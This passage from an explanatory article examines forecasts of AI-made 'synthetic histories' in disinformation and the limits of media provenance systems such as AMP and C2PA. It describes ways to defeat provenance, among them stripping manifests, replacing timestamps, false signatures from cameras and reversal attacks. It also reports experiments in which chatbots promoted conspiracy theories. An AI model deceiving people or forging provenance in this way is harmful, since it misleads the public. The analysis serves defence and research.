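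These stories meet the criteria for number and duration, and the operators aimed them at an election year. But they are separate scandals with shared themes, and they don't build on one another as a dated sequence would. DFRLab also reports no revision in response to the audience. A sample of 15 campaigns drew 149.5 million views but only about 176,000 likes, replies and other interactions, or roughly one for every 850 views. In that sample, 91% of the posts were in English, so the operators probably cared more about how foreigners saw Armenia than about persuading Armenian voters.

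On this evidence, neither campaign passes all four tests. Investigators may miss revision even when it happens, because they can see an operator's posts but not why the operator chose them. Microsoft's researchers don't treat the forecast as fulfilled either. In January 2026, three months after the PRISONBREAK findings came out, Young and colleagues wrote that compositional deepfakes "will surface".

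### Does the technology matter that much?

Several scholars doubted this prediction from the start. In The Atlantic's *Conspiracy Theories Have a New Best Friend* (2023), the political scientist Joseph Uscinski said people had predicted the same thing about the internet. He had found no evidence that belief in conspiracy theories rose with social media use, or during the pandemic. In his view, people accept such theories because they fit existing beliefs or come from a trusted source. Horvitz had cited a book by Uscinski and Joseph Parent on why conspiracy theories spread in times of crisis.

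Alice Marwick, who studies media, objected that a focus on AI distracts from why a false story would resonate. The article also cited research suggesting that deepfakes offer surprisingly little advantage over mislabeled footage or an invented news report. The New Atlantis makes a similar point about Ukraine. Days before the 2022 invasion, Russia apparently staged a roadside bombing with a car full of corpses, which took a week to disprove, while people debunked the Zelenskyy deepfake within minutes.

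The staged bombing is evidence against the need for deepfakes, but not against Horvitz's larger idea, which includes staged events. He replied in the same article that propagandists used to rely on intuition, but AI would let them test and improve their stories faster and more precisely. The fakes would look better, and propagandists could easily place many of them on a timeline.

Newer evidence supports Horvitz most clearly on speed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in 18,978 conversations. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had received extra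 coaching disappeared. His claim about fidelity also has support, since the Evin video fooled newsrooms and viewers now struggle to recognize the best synthetic clips. The small gains from personalization are evidence against his claim about precision.

Other findings support the skeptics. PRISONBREAK's calls to march on the prison got almost no response, apart from one post with 46,000 views. In the conspiracy experiments, people whose belief in a theory had grown were not clearly more willing to post in support of it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favor fell by 24 points. False explanations can also spread very quickly without an elaborate record to support them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* that within a week of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate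 Donald Trump, half of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11% believed it. Almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman at the time.

Uscinski's evidence predates today's generators, so it can't rule out a later rise. A stable average could also hide one false story that mattered for a few days. But he and Marwick make the stronger argument about causes, because nobody has yet shown that arranging fakes into a history persuades more people than an ordinary rumor that suits them.

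### Defending against a campaign

Horvitz wanted trusted reporters on the ground and citizens filming from several positions. Their accounts are useful because no single forger controls them all. At Evin, Human Rights Watch used satellite images, heat data, informed sources and early videos to establish when the strikes took place. BBC Persian identified the explosion clip as a fabrication, but only after other outlets had published it. Horvitz also warned that a forger might fake footage from many "citizens" at once, which is one reason he wanted cameras to certify time and place. Reliable timestamps would also make backdating harder.

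Horvitz called for media education that includes prebunking, which teaches people about a manipulation technique before they encounter it. He cited a 2022 study by Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, whose field experiment on YouTube found that short videos raised the share of viewers who could recognize a technique by about five percentage points. That gain is modest, and emotional language or a false choice between two options is easier to recognize than a false history whose parts appear to confirm one another.

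Correcting people afterwards can work too. Costello and colleagues recruited Americans who held conspiratorial views about the Trump shooting (472 people) or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people), within 11 days of each event. A conversation with an AI that argued against their theory lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about something else, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of known facts. Evidence that the effect carried over to later events was mixed. When little was known about the gunman, the AI relied more on urging caution. Such caution may be less convincing against a synthetic history, which would offer plenty of apparent evidence while few facts were known.

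In the experiments where a chatbot promoted conspiracy theories, a correction left participants' belief 5.8 points below where it had started. But those participants learned immediately that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation then rebutted its false claims. Outside a laboratory, someone would first have to find the people who had been deceived and persuade them to listen.

Horvitz's remaining proposal was to watch known disinformation groups for signs that they were planting or removing material, or releasing deepfakes in sequence. DFRLab's work on Armenia shows how investigators can do part of this without judging whether any video is fake. DFRLab compared the page structure, design and registration records of 12 websites and linked ten of them. Articles in fluent Armenian on three of the sites contained stray Russian words, which suggests machine translation. Two of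 the linked sites used addresses that had belonged to an Armenian news company and a travel agency until about 2019. Someone re-registered both in October and November 2025, before the election year began.

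## Certifying where media came from: AMP, C2PA and their limits

A broadcaster can certify the videos it publishes by signing them. Viewers can then check that a clip came from that broadcaster and learn its provenance, meaning its origin and editing history. This check works however good forgeries become, whereas people who try to detect fakes have to keep up with those who make them. Certification gives viewers no information about unsigned clips.

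In a post for Microsoft (2021), Horvitz wrote that his work on certifying media began at the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2019, where he watched several deepfakes of political leaders with the director of a major news organization. The director asked him, "What can we do?" Horvitz sketched a system that combined watermarks, strong security and a record of permitted edits. He then recruited Microsoft colleagues, including the signal-processing expert Henrique Malvar and the security specialist Paul England. He wanted "glass-to-glass" certification, in which the pixels on a viewer's screen would faithfully represent the light that reached the camera.

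The team built its first prototype that year. England, Malvar and colleagues (2020) described the system in *AMP: Authentication of Media via Provenance*. Also in 2020, Microsoft, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times set up Project Origin to develop the idea for news. Adobe was leading a similar effort, the Content Authenticity Initiative, which gave creators a way to claim authorship. In February 2021 Microsoft, the BBC, Adobe, Arm, Intel and Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) to write one open standard that drew on both projects. Origin's technical specification is now part of C2PA, according to Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media*. Origin's news work moved to the IPTC, a press standards body that keeps a list of verified publishers.

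Microsoft has a stake in the standard's success because it co-founded C2PA and builds the technology into products such as its image generator, Designer. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* credits the company with helping to start an ecosystem of more than 6,000 members and affiliates. Horvitz's group has been frank about the weaknesses of provenance, but its studies are not independent evaluations.

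### One news video, step by step

Suppose a broadcaster wants to publish a ten-minute video through AMP.

1. The broadcaster encodes the video at several quality levels and adds an imperceptible watermark, a hidden signal that software can read. It carries an identifier for the video and the address of the broadcaster's own lookup service.
2. Software divides each version into chunks, for example of ten seconds, and computes a cryptographic hash of each one. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the data changes.
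3. The broadcaster lists the hashes in a manifest, along with details such as its name and the title, and signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate links that key to the broadcaster.
4. The broadcaster registers the manifest's own hash on a ledger, a permanent record that a group of organizations runs jointly. The ledger returns a signed receipt.
5. The manifest goes into a database that anyone can search by chunk hash.

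When someone plays the video, the browser hashes each chunk as it arrives and looks up the manifest. It accepts a chunk if

H(cᵢ) = hᵢ and Verify(K, M, s) = true

where cᵢ is the chunk, hᵢ is its hash in the manifest M, s is the signature and K is the broadcaster's public key. The browser also checks the ledger's receipt, then displays a green check mark. If it finds no manifest, it looks for the watermark, which can lead it back to the original video for comparison. England and colleagues tuned the watermark to survive light editing but not heavy changes such as a replaced face.

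Chunks let the browser start checking before it has the whole file. Recompressing a video still changes every hash, so AMP lets a platform that does this sign a new manifest pointing back to the original. But a dishonest platform could sign a manifest linking an unrelated video to the original, so viewers' software still has to decide which platforms to trust.

England and colleagues tested whether the ledger could handle the load they expected, which was up to a billion new entries a day, or about 11,575 a second. Even the slowest setup handled 30,013 a second. The test covered only the registration of short text records, so it doesn't show how well the rest of the system would scale. Their estimate of 1.4 terabytes for the database index is too low for the system they described. It covers only the 22 billion chunks of original video they expected each year, at 64 bytes per chunk. With the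 99 recompressed versions they assumed for every video, there would be 2.2 trillion chunks, which would need about 140 terabytes. That is too much for the single machine they proposed, but they also explained how to divide the index among several.

Checking a few seconds at a time would also suit the live certification that Horvitz later proposed, but in AMP the publisher prepares the list of hashes before releasing the video. In a call, the camera would have to sign each chunk as it filmed, and the calling software would have to sign the result whenever it compressed the video for a slow connection.

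### What C2PA changed, and what a signature proves

AMP was a complete service with its own ledger and database, while C2PA is a standard that any company can build into its products and that doesn't require a shared ledger. The manifest normally travels inside the file, which the AMP team had hoped for but expected to take years. The manifest can record each edit and any use of AI, and apps show it to users as Content Credentials. Leica sold the first consumer camera with the feature in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Image generators now attach manifests too, so a system that began as a way to certify real news footage also labels synthetic media.

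A valid manifest proves that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed the protected content since, but not that the content is true. If the people who apparently staged a roadside bombing before the invasion of Ukraine had filmed it with a C2PA camera, the footage would have had a valid signature. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signature also cannot reveal events that nobody recorded in the manifest.

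In his 2022 paper, Horvitz described the manifest as "tamper-proof". "Tamper-evident" would have been more accurate, because a signature exposes changes but doesn't prevent anyone from removing the manifest. Taking a screenshot removes it, as do most ways of uploading a file to a website. Someone can then sign the copy with a different certificate. In the same paper, Horvitz called for red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its flaws, and asked how attackers might remove and replace manifests and watermarks.

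### When can a checker be confident?

His own team took up that question in the January 2026 study. Young and colleagues considered media created and signed in a secure data center and protected by a C2PA manifest, a watermark that pointed to a stored copy of the manifest, and a fingerprint. A fingerprint is an approximate code that stays the same after small changes to a file, so software can use it to find similar files in a database.

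They then worked through what a checker might find after various attacks and errors. The manifest had three possible results, and the watermark and fingerprint had five each. Of the 75 combinations, they listed 60 as possible.

| What the checker finds | Confidence | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| A valid attached manifest whose hash matches the file | High | 16 |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches | High | 4 |
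| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest whose hash does not match | Low | 10 |
| A fingerprint match only | Lowest | 18 |
| No usable match | None | 12 |

Some combinations are far more common than others, so the 20 high-confidence combinations do not mean that checks succeed a third of the time. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no provenance at all until more people adopt C2PA. Fingerprints never produce high confidence, because two different pictures can have the same fingerprint and a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint.

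The watermark route also works only when someone has removed the manifest but left the rest of the file intact. If a platform compresses the video again, the watermark may survive, but the hash won't match and confidence drops to low. That would exclude many of the copies people see on social media, unless platforms sign the versions they create, which Young and colleagues suggest they explore.

Signing on offline devices is another weak point. The owner of a personal computer can alter the software that writes the manifest and get a valid signature on a false record. Phones protect their signing software better. Young and colleagues conclude that high confidence isn't feasible for conventional cameras and recorders that sign without a connection, and they want manufacturers to add secure enclaves, which are areas of hardware that the owner cannot alter. This is awkward for Horvitz's original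 goal, because provenance currently gives its strongest assurance for AI images made in a data center and weaker assurance for photographs of real events. Microsoft sells cloud computing, so it benefits from a preference for signing in data centers, but problems with real cameras support the conclusion.

### Reversal attacks

Even an accurate manifest can mislead people. In one of the study's examples, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a real photograph. The tool correctly records that AI changed part of the image, but a website reduces that record to an "AI" label, and viewers dismiss a real event as invented. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack because it makes authentic media appear synthetic. Other reversal attacks make synthetic media appear authentic, for instance with a stolen signing certificate.

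They advise companies to show the public only high-confidence results and to reserve weaker signals, such as fingerprint matches, for forensic investigators. That should prevent some false labels, but it would not stop the attack on the photograph, because the manifest is valid and confidence is high. Showing viewers the original picture and marking the part that changed would defend against that attack.

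Platforms don't yet do this consistently. The study's appendix follows one image from Microsoft Designer across several sites. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, displayed the credentials icon automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, labels appeared after the uploader chose to disclose the use of AI. One image is too small a test to rank the platforms, but labels that rely on uploaders to disclose AI use offer little protection against people who intend to deceive.

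### Failures in cameras and certificates

The most detailed outside criticism comes from researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) summarize their security analysis of C2PA in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. They conclude that the standard does not meet its own security goals and that people should not yet rely on it for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

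One of their examples is the Nikon Z6 III, a camera that Adam Horshack had shown could sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, an Adobe checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation, and C2PA's rules don't require tools to check for revocations.

In another example, the researchers changed the location recorded in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. A checking tool displayed the false location without a warning because the signature did not cover that part of the file. They also found that signed media can stop validating when certificates expire. An image from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file was unchanged.

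Young and colleagues hope that C2PA's conformance program, which certifies products and keeps a list of trusted signers, will help. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and nobody examines the source code. They don't dispute the underlying cryptography, and most of the flaws look fixable. Version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of the rest.

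### Would provenance expose a backdated recording?

Backdated recordings are a harder test. In the chemical plant example, two recordings dated April and May surfaced after the June explosion. Horvitz hoped that public ledgers would make such backdating difficult. A trusted timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain date, and an honest service would not give a file made in June an April date.

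But the backdated fakes could have no timestamp, and how suspicious that is depends on what share of genuine recordings have one. If 5% do, then 95% of genuine recordings and all the backdated fakes lack one. A missing timestamp is then only 1.05 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine recording, so it is almost worthless as evidence. If 95% of genuine recordings had timestamps, the ratio would be 20. England and colleagues recognized this problem in 2020. They expected it to take years for most media to have manifests, and suggested that browsers show no notice about unsigned media until then.

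Timestamps would also do little against a forger who prepares several false stories in advance, timestamps them all, and releases the one that best fits later events. The genuine date might make the story more convincing. A timestamp doesn't show that footage is recent either, since anyone can timestamp an old video today.

Another flaw, found by Golaszewski and colleagues, is that an attacker can replace a C2PA timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. An honest timestamping service issues only the current time, so the replacement should only be able to make a file look newer. That would still help someone pass off an old atrocity as recent.

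### People who cannot sign, or dare not

As signed media becomes common, viewers may distrust media that isn't signed. Young and colleagues worry about the effect on people who film human rights abuses without access to provenance tools. They cite *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide*, a 2025 essay by WITNESS, a group that helps people document abuses on video. The evidence that most needs protection may come from old phones or from places where the authorities have cut off the internet. This is a reason not to treat a missing manifest as a warning sign, even when most media has one.

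Other people have a suitable device but would be in danger if a signature identified them. Microsoft Research lists retaliation, coercion and unwanted tracking among the risks, and its cryptographers have released a prototype that hides the signer's identity while keeping the signature verifiable. For the same reason, Horvitz had asked in 2022 for watermarks that allowed anonymous publication. However, a viewer who doesn't know who signed a video can't judge whether to believe that person.

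Two of C2PA's weaknesses also stem from privacy concerns. Its designers let devices leave location data unsigned so that people could remove it later, and they made revocation checks optional partly because a check can reveal what someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that both choices were unnecessary, and propose extra signatures for edited location data and downloadable lists of revoked certificates.

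### Laws that require marks

Although these problems remain, the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Older systems had until 2 December (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), and that grace period has now ended (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

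California's AI Transparency Act has also applied since 2 August. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and supply a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The law at first covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that an amendment enacted on 30 September removed that threshold immediately. Large platforms must let users inspect provenance data from 1 January 2027, and makers of cameras and other recording devices must give users the option to add it from 2028.

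Young and colleagues criticized the California act before that amendment, when it required marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. They objected that novices can erase visible marks, and that researchers have removed hidden ones almost perfectly with little loss of quality. Companies that sign the EU's more cautious code of practice promise to make marks non-removable "to the best of their abilities", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

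Young and colleagues also feared that California's rule for platforms would spread unreliable information. The rule covered any provenance data in a widely adopted format. That could include the ordinary date and camera details in a photograph, which anyone can edit.

Both laws mainly require companies to mark what their AI systems produce. A forger who runs an open-source generator can leave the mark out, so an unmarked video may still be fake. California's rule for recording devices is closer to what Horvitz set out to do in 2019, but it covers only devices made from 2028 onward and lets the person filming choose whether to mark the recording.
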